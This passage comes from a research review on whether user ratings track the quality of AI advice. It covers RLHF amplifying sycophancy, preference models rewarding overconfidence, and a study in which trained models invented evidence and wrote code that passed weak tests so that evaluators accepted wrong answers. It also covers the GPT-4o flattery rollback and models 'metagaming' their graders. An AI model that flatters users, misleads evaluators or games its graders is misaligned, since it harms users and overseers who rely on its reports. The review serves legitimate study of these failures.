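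Timing may explain part of the difference. Flagged conversations became more common during the period, especially from about June 2025, and the thumbs-up rate for all conversations also rose, from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. That rate averaged about 83% from June onwards, so even if every flagged conversation had come from those months, timing would explain only about 3 percentage points of their advantage over the baseline.

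The same trends make another of the researchers' analyses hard to interpret. In months when mental health was a more popular topic, a larger share of conversations about it had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. Any two things that rise steadily over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

Most flagged conversations were also probably moderate cases, if the rated sample resembled the general one. Someone who regularly asks what to do about a difficult job may get good advice and be right to rate it highly. The measure records that the user handed over a decision, but this is overreliance only if the advice was wrong. The higher ratings are a warning sign, but they do not by themselves show a gap between ratings and performance.

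### Regret and later ratings

Some transcripts contained signs that harm had already happened. Users had sent family members, romantic interests or ex-partners messages that Claude had written or coached, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In transcripts with these signs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's script or adopted its value judgements.

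Ratings stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. These users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and some lost money or damaged their health. Most kept these beliefs and expressed no regret.

Ratings can evidently reflect harm that the user has noticed. A person who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, but a person who now believes in a conspiracy thinks Claude has helped them discover the truth. Similarly, in the older usability tests, people gave top ratings to tasks they had failed, partly because they did not realise they had failed.

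However, this contrast is partly a result of the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions and value judgements by the user's regret, so these users' low ratings are not surprising. The researchers could identify a harmful false belief from what the user did because of it, even if the user expressed no regret. They would have missed someone who sent a scripted message, damaged a friendship and never mentioned it to Claude. The results therefore don't show how people rate harmful scripts in general.

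The timing of the rating also matters. A user who gives a well-written message a thumbs-up before sending it cannot know how the recipient will react. A rating given a week later could reflect that reaction, but only if the user connects it with the advice.

In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated user ratings gave no sign of a possible harm from flattery. The 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People with the sycophantic AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it may not be real.

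### Testing a preference model

Developers often train assistants using a preference model, a model that predicts which answer people would rate higher. The assistant learns to produce answers that score well. If the preference model gives higher scores to disempowering answers, training will tend to make them more common.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which an assistant writes N answers to the same prompt, the preference model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly. This gives a rough idea of what training would encourage without training a new assistant.

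Suppose 40% of an assistant's answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a preference model is used to select one of N answers. If the model always ranks disempowering answers below harmless ones, the selected answer will be disempowering only when all N are, which has a probability of 0.4^N. If it always ranks them above harmless ones, the selected answer will be disempowering unless all N are harmless, so the probability is 1 − 0.6^N.

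| Answers to choose from (N) | Always avoids | Indifferent | Always favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% | 64% |
| 4 | 3% | 40% | 87% |
| 8 | less than 1% | 40% | 98% |

For the test, the researchers had a version of Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for a disempowering answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to lead to such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another version of Claude judged which were disempowering. The preference model was about the same size as Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

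Choosing from more answers, up to all 32, did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference model did little to discourage such answers, though it did not strongly reward them either, despite what the thumbs-up data might suggest. An assistant that already gave disempowering answers would probably keep giving them if its developers relied on this preference model alone.

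The flat result does not prove that the preference model was indifferent. It may have favoured disempowering answers to some prompts and avoided them on others, so that the two effects cancelled out. The AI judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and such random errors make a real preference harder to detect. Because the prompts were artificial, the test provides little evidence of how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

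### People who want someone else to decide

In one of the artificial conversations, a user has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten and is too tired to concentrate. The user asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to stop, eat whatever is quickest, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also tells them to eat first, then return to the report, but adds that they know their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The AI judge classed only the first answer as disempowering.

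The preference model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these scores are on the usual log-odds scale, the model predicted that people would prefer the first about 73% of the time. The researchers published three more pairs, about a toddler's tantrum, a child upset by a divorce and a roommate who pays bills late. By the same calculation, the model predicted that people would prefer the more directive answer in these pairs 60% to 67% of the time. The researchers chose all four pairs as examples of the model favouring disempowering answers, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often it does so.

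The first answer does the tired user no obvious harm. The two answers give nearly the same advice, and the second leaves the user with a decision they have just asked not to make. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer" as well as a weakness of training on short-term preferences. They also say that deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values.

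In the roommate example, the user has a message ready but worries that sending it will make living together awkward. In the higher-scoring answer, the AI tells them to send it and promises that they will feel relieved. In the other, it recommends much the same thing but also asks what they fear the roommate might say and whether anything about the roommate's personality makes a bad reaction likely. The AI has never met the roommate, so the user's replies could change the best advice. A user who wants the matter settled may still prefer the answer without questions.

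## Models trained on human approval

Unlike best-of-N sampling, where a developer picks from answers the assistant already gives, training changes which answers it tends to give. If people's ratings favour answers that are wrong but convincing, training on those ratings can make the assistant better at getting people to accept its mistakes.

### From ratings to a reward

A language model first learns to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows such a model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then rambling text about the governor of Florida and John McCain. A model with further training answers in one sentence. Much of this difference is style, which developers often teach with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

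People first compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a preference model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If the preference model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will split evenly between them, and if answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% will prefer A. During training, the assistant answers many prompts and the preference model scores the answers. A training algorithm uses these scores as rewards, making high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a similar way, by training a model to predict which answers would get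 a thumbs-up.

An accurate answer earns a higher reward only if raters can tell that it is accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the last stage can magnify a small bias in the ratings. In the ideal case, training multiplies the frequency of each answer by

e^(*β* × score),

and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. The number *β* measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores.

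Suppose an assistant answers a hard question confidently but wrongly 20% of the time, and cautiously but correctly 80% of the time. Raters cannot easily check the answers, and 55% of them prefer the confident one. The preference model therefore scores the confident answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Training multiplies the odds of the confident wrong answer by (0.55/0.45)^*β*.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Confident wrong answers |
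|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

If 55% of raters had preferred the correct answer instead, training with *β* = 10 would have reduced the wrong answers to about 3%. An assistant that gave the confident wrong answer only 0.1% of the time before training would give it only 0.7% of the time after training on the original ratings, which favored that answer. A small bias in the ratings therefore does the most harm on questions where the assistant already errs fairly often.

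Similarly, a training reward led OpenAI's models to keep mentioning goblins, a harmless habit that OpenAI describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The reward was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which made the word nearly 80 times as common per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples. A habit of sounding too sure could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice.

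Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available preference models for a bias towards agreement. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Although the preference models favoured the correction on most prompts, a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic over the full set than before that training.

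### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer against a passage of nearly 4,000 words. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

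The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different preference model to provide the reward. One preference model was trained on judgements that people had made, without a time limit, about similar arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a preference model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

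| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | Little | Little | Little |
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

"Approval" here means that evaluators thought the answer was correct. The last row shows overreliance only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing two wrong answers to the same question were.

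Training with the specific reward made wrong answers more persuasive but not right ones, and evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points but their approval rate by only 6.0. If correctness hardly changed, the share of all answers that were both right and approved must have fallen by nearly 5 points.

The evaluators stayed careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after its training, and their average time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. Most evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

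Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. Afterwards it argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read after training, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

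In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, using the right answers and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than in the main experiment. On the questions, the reward did not depend on the models' arguments, which stayed unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have rejected the training that made them more accurate.

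The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and evaluators who didn't have time to read the whole passage. No one appears to have published a direct replication with a current model, so the size of the effect may be very different today. But the specific preference model was trained on preferences from people who were under no time pressure, so the problem can arise without hurried raters.

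### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI wrote in a first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

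OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to rewarding sycophancy because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings favour agreement more than independent raters' judgements do, since a user with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

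Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up is likely to do well on these tests even if its advice has become worse, so they were a poor check on this change.

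Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. The company chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

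The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

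OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B tests or for the rise in sycophancy, and it did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. This makes the case weaker evidence of what caused the flattery than an experiment would be. It is better evidence of how a developer can go wrong, because OpenAI had favourable ratings and a warning from experts, and followed the ratings. User feedback did help reveal the problem after the release.

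Ratings given with hindsight would be more informative, but they are slow to collect. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating that hindsight during training instead. The simulation would have to predict a response's consequences well, which is difficult for the personal advice that worried OpenAI.

### Preference models and uncertainty

An assistant can receive a lower reward in training for honestly saying "I'm not sure." In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a preference model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human comparisons used to train such models showed a bias against hedges but no preference for emphatic wording. Models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, whereas models without it did the opposite.

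*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that preference models similarly favoured answers with high numerical confidence scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in five newer models, including the one that then led a standard ranking. All five scored wrong answers higher when the answers were stated directly than when they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this phrase to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

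Fein and colleagues argue that a capable preference model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. This ranking would encourage honesty. Suppose the four answers score 10, 8, 3 and 0 points. An assistant with a probability *p* of being right can expect 10*p* points from a direct answer and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from a hedged one, so hedging scores higher on average when *p* is below 60%. If the preference model instead scores every hedged answer below the same answer given directly, the assistant can expect more points for sounding sure, however likely it is to be wrong.

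The researchers reduced the bias without retraining the preference models. They compared a model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the activity along that direction before the model calculated its score. The models then favoured direct wording on questions where they could pick out the right answer and hedged wording where they could not. Their accuracy on a general test did not fall significantly. But the method did not work well for sycophancy, which seems to depend on more than one simple feature.

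OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a model may learn to sound overconfident or "trick" a fallible grader because this earns a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. OpenAI then compared this version with an earlier model, o3.

| Deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
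|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Research with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI had trained the model for these kinds of situations. On a separate test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. The two models also differed in other ways, so the training may not account for all of either improvement.

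Rewarding caution can also go wrong, because a model can hedge everything to avoid being caught in an error. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, therefore includes a penalty for excessive hedging. Each description can contain a certain number of phrases such as "possibly" without penalty, depending on its length. Each further one multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges leave about 61% of it. The penalty is based on the number of hedges, regardless of whether the doubt was justified, so it limits hedging without teaching the model when to be unsure.

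Attempts to correct preference models' bias towards long answers have already overshot. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Written principles and automated graders

Developers can now train assistants on more than human ratings. They can write principles for how an assistant should behave and have another model grade its answers against them, or they can use tasks whose answers a computer can check. If most of the reward comes from these sources, experiments on human approval may be poor evidence about current assistants.

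There is good evidence that such training can reduce sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster version. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The result with real users matters more, because a model could do well on a fixed set without behaving better in ordinary use.

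*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar approach. An automated check found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then had Claude write pairs of answers to invented relationship problems in which the user pushed back. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles, called a constitution.

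The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic tested it by having it continue conversations that users had shared through the thumbs buttons and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The ratings helped the company find difficult cases, and users' approval did not count as success. This seems a better use of ratings, given that users had rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude above average. But many things change between models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new training contributed.

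A model can also become too critical. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (too discouraging, dismissive or moralising). Measuring sycophancy alone would not have detected this increase. Developers need to penalise both faults, but personal advice seldom has an agreed answer against which to judge whether a response is too agreeable or too critical.

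Checkable tasks avoid this difficulty when the check is complete, as in the control experiment by Wen and colleagues. The reward in their main programming experiment was also automated, but the model still learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Replacing human raters with software therefore does not help if the software misses the same errors that people do.

Models can also learn to please their graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about both the task and how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI changed how it graded answers during training, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautions that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

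It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please a grader. If researchers teach a model that the grader likes a certain style of code and it starts using that style, it may be seeking the reward, or it may assume that the user likes the style too. OpenAI has therefore developed a test in which the model learns that the grader wants one thing and the user or the company's leadership wants another, so it has to choose between them.

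*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5, raises a related worry about penalising sycophancy. It accepts that making obvious flattery more subtle is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that a model might eventually learn flattery that people do not notice, which would be more dangerous. The falling scores cannot show whether this is happening, because a grader that misses subtle flattery would also record an improvement. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement with false beliefs to stop training from increasing it (about 0.2 points for the confident wrong answers in the example above). This remedy has the same weakness, because it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

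Users' preferences can shape an assistant even when its developer trains it against flattery. OpenAI trained the system that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question partly on how often users preferred each response, along with measured correctness. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, the company made it "warmer and friendlier", according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, and the change may well have been harmless. But when a developer changes an assistant to please users, their protection depends on whether its tests can detect changes that users like but that make the assistant worse.

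## Where the gap appears and where it does not

How often users rate the worse design higher matters if developers use ratings to train and choose assistants. Counting the experiments in which this happened would not give a reliable estimate, because researchers are more likely to measure both ratings and performance when they suspect that ratings mislead. But comparing the experiments can show which kinds of design users are most likely to misjudge.

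The table groups the main comparisons by how ratings related to performance. The higher-rated design, if there is one, comes first, and the figures follow the same order. A dash means there is no comparable figure. The rows on students come from two experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Task and participants | Designs | When the advice was wrong | Overall performance | Ratings |
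|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversal between averages** | | | | |
| Fat in meals, 65 online workers | Ingredient lists, example plates | Followed it: 52%, 37% | 73%, 74% correct | Preferred by 63%, 37% |
| Medical questions, 404 people | Plain answers, first-person hedges | Followed it: 67%, 48–56% | 64%, 73% correct | Desire to use: 3.25, 2.91 (of 5) |
| Factual questions, 308 people | Explanations, sources | Followed it: 83%, 68% | 48%, 53% correct | Justification: 5.5, 4.2 (of 7) |
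| Imagined conflicts, 1,605 people | Flattery, criticism | Flattery moved people away from the forum's verdict | – | Quality 0.6 to 0.9 points higher for flattery (of 7) |
| Arguments about long texts, 35 evaluators | Model after training on approval, model before | Accepted it: 65%, 41% | 42%, 57% of judgements correct | Approval 6 points higher after training |
| **Correlation across participants only** | | | | |
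| Carbohydrates in meals, 199 online workers | Simple explainable AI, forcing functions | Followed it: 64%, 48% | 56%, 57% correct | Trust: 3.91, 3.72 (of 5), no clear difference |
| **Ratings that did not predict performance** | | | | |
| Production planning | What-if tool, no tool | – | No clear difference | People believed the tool helped |
| Production planning | What-if tool, formula | – | Formula much better | No preference |
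| Reviews and logic questions, 1,626 people | Best explanations, none | – | No clear difference | Found useful by 63–70%, 45–57% |
| Incomes and professions, 26 people | Features, examples | Only features made people less accurate | 61–64%, 71% correct | Preferred by 11, 10 |
| AI-written plans, 214 people | Both kinds of question, assumption questions | No clear difference | No clear difference | Both kinds more helpful |
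| Written cases, 70 physicians | AI first, physician first | – | Scores of 85%, 82%, no clear difference | Enjoyed by 96%, 98% |
| **Agreement** | | | | |
| Medium mazes, 170 people (38 others for the valuation) | Drawn path, written path | People followed it less with the drawn path | – | Drawn path worth 19 more credits |
| Statistical analyses, 48 people | Several analyses, one | Several lowered the weight on an extreme result | – | Two-thirds preferred several |
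| A web agent's answers, 12 employees | Checklist, text, flowchart | – | 77%, 63%, 57% correct | Checklist ranked best |
| Visual puzzles, 100 students | Probabilities, written explanations | Correct: 38%, 16% | 61%, 57% correct, no clear difference | Clarity: 4.42, 3.50 (of 5) |
| Logic questions, 80 students | Model's explanations, experts' explanations | Correct: 48%, 36% | 73%, 56% correct | Clarity: 4.40, 3.70 (of 5) |
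| **Lower ratings without a clear gain** | | | | |
| X-rays of dogs, 19 radiologists | Advice at once, deciding first | Correct: 62%, 66% | 91%, 90% correct | Useful on 36%, 17% of images |
| Feedback on emails, 198 people | Ordinary model, accuracy-first model | – | Emails about equally good | Accuracy-first less satisfying |

In every reversal, the designs differed in what the AI told people, such as how sure it sounded or whether it took their side. None of the reversals came from a cognitive forcing function. The nearest case is in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people high in Need for Cognition caught more errors with forcing but trusted and liked it less. The evidence for that pattern is modest. The hedges on medical answers also helped partly because they led people to search the web, but searching was optional.

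The row on long texts is a special case because approving an answer meant judging it correct, so the rating and the decision were the same act. The experiment shows that training an AI on approval can make people's judgements worse, but it doesn't show that people enjoyed the more misleading answers.

The lower-rated designs also led to more correct decisions overall on the medical and factual questions, where the AI was wrong half the time, but not in the fat experiment, where it was wrong on only a quarter of the plates.

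The last group in the table shows that an unpopular safeguard may not work. Forcing functions also failed in Vejandla and colleagues' experiment on psychiatric violence risk.

### The same features in two kinds of task

The rows differ in their tasks, participants and rating questions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Cohen and colleagues kept more of these constant. They recruited university students in science and technology, paid them for each right answer, and gave each student ten hard questions, six of which the AI got right. Twenty students used each design.

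In one experiment, students chose the missing panel in a visual pattern. Those without AI got 24.6% right, while those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the design. The AI showed either its answer alone or its answer with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it, or its probability for each option. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these designs. Ratings and performance agreed weakly. Students who saw the probabilities were the most accurate and gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, but only the difference in clarity was statistically significant.

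The other experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, as Bansal and colleagues had done. The expert-written explanations came from their earlier research.

| | Model's explanation | Experts' explanation | Probabilities | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, student agreed | 89% | 68% | 55% | 63% |
| AI wrong, student correct | 48% | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 56% | 47% | 49% |
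| Understanding (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 3.85 | 3.26 | – |
| Clarity (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.74 | – |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 3.80 | 4.00 | – |

Probabilities had the best ratings on the visual puzzles, but on the logic questions they had the lowest rating for understanding and the lowest accuracy. People's opinion of a feature evidently depends on the task, and here it changed in the same direction as their accuracy. If ratings were unrelated to accuracy, the top-rated of the three designs would also have the highest accuracy in both experiments one time in nine, so the match is encouraging but could easily be luck.

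The model's explanations clearly improved overall accuracy on the logic questions. They may also have helped people catch more errors than the experts' explanations did, but this is less certain. With 20 students judging four wrong answers each, people made 38 correct decisions out of 80 with the model's explanations and 29 with the experts', a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for catching errors, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

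Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal tasks. On the logic questions, the model also often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of its errors. The two experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so they cannot separate these causes.

A smaller experiment in the same paper did find a mismatch. In it, 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each.

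| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose when people saw the AI's answer, but confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. However, no group took a third look at the puzzles without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence may come from the extra look.

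### Possible causes of the gap

More effort does not always lower ratings. People preferred the more demanding display of statistical analyses and found the longest set of questions about AI-written plans the most helpful. Ratings can also differ when effort is similar, as they did for flattery and criticism, which take about the same effort to read. Effort may still lower ratings when people see no benefit from it, as when a radiologist finishes a reading and then has to go back over it.

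Participants seldom found out which recommendations were wrong, and this may have lowered their ratings of designs that helped them catch errors. Suppose an AI makes four errors in 16 decisions, and someone using design A notices one of them while someone using design B notices three. The AI appears to be wrong 6% of the time to the design A user and 19% of the time to the design B user, who may trust it less because design B helped them notice more errors. If both then learned the right answers, they would see the same error rate of 25%. The design A user would also learn that the AI had misled them three times, compared with once for the design B user, and their ratings might then favour design B.

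Researchers could test this with the procedure in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), where people learn after each decision whether they and the AI were right, then rate their trust from 0 to 10. If the account is correct, giving users of both designs this feedback should shrink or reverse the gap in trust.

Ease of checking fits the maze results, where people followed wrong advice less often with the drawn path and also valued it more. Example plates and links to sources also helped people reject wrong advice, but people rated the alternatives higher. Ease of checking therefore seems to predict performance better than it predicts ratings.

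**Expertise.** None of the experiments with professionals produced a clear reversal, but the two in the table had only 19 and 70 participants. Expertise also does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics were significantly more confident in their diagnoses when they used an AI, but not significantly more accurate. Senior clinicians checked the AI's output more actively than junior ones, so experience may change how people use advice.

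**Seeing both designs.** Letting people compare designs directly did not prevent reversals. They occurred in the experiments on fat and factual questions, where participants saw both designs, and in those on medical questions and imagined conflicts, where participants saw only one. Agreement also occurred under both arrangements. People who try both designs learn how each one feels to use, but not how many errors they missed with each.

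None of these explanations accounts for every case in the table. In the reversals, the design people preferred usually made the AI's answer more convincing or more agreeable, whether or not the answer was right. Even the ingredient lists may fit this pattern, since Buçinca and colleagues suspect that they made the AI look more competent. But a convincing explanation can also help, as the logic questions show, so the risk comes from features that are as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones.

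### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, so they can check conclusions drawn from selected cases. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of AI explanations. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people without help by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person given only the advice about 52.5% of the time.

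The style of explanation made no significant difference on average, though it could still make a large difference on particular tasks. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag measured the share of all decisions that were correct, which can hide opposite effects on decisions where the AI's advice was right and those where it was wrong.

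*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. Together with Haag's result, this suggests that explanations may often raise trust without improving decisions much. But the two analyses cover different studies and use different measures, so comparing them cannot show whether the explanations that people trusted most helped them least.

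Even when people's trust matches an AI's reliability, their decisions may not improve. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust in the AI but did not improve the decisions they made with it.

No published meta-analysis appears to pool experiments on cognitive forcing functions, or to compare ratings with performance across AI-assisted decisions. The closest substitute is Hornbæk and Law's analysis of ordinary software, which found a weak positive correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness. Few studies may be available for a similar analysis of AI-assisted decisions. Haag excluded 101 articles because they did not measure task performance, and kept 27.

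### Ratings after the first session

Nearly all the experiments in the table measure only first impressions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions, so it cannot show whether an effect lasts. A forcing function might become less annoying with practice, or people might learn to click through it. Either change could create or remove a gap between ratings and performance.

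The few studies that follow people for longer leave this open. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), physicians rated an AI assistant each day for how much time it saved and how well it supported their decisions. Neither rating changed significantly over five days, but only ten physicians took part on all five, too few to rule out a moderate change. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable. Neither finding comes from a comparison between interfaces.

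The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues compared designs, but in conversations about personal matters, so it did not measure how often people followed wrong advice. No published experiment appears to have compared interfaces while tracking both overreliance and ratings for several weeks.

### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Ratings and performance sometimes agree, so it is too strong to claim that people like a design less the more it protects them from wrong advice. The claim is weakest for forcing functions, even though researchers make it most often about them. There is no clear evidence that forcing functions make people trust an interface less or want to use it less.

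The cases support a narrower generalisation: high ratings are not good evidence that people can reject an AI's wrong advice, and people may give higher ratings to the design that leads them to accept more of it. This seems most likely when a feature makes right and wrong answers equally convincing and people cannot easily see the errors. This condition is a hypothesis drawn from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on new ones. A large experiment in which forcing functions clearly reduced both overreliance and trust would count against it, because forcing functions do not make the AI's answers more or less convincing.

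## Choosing a design when ratings and performance disagree

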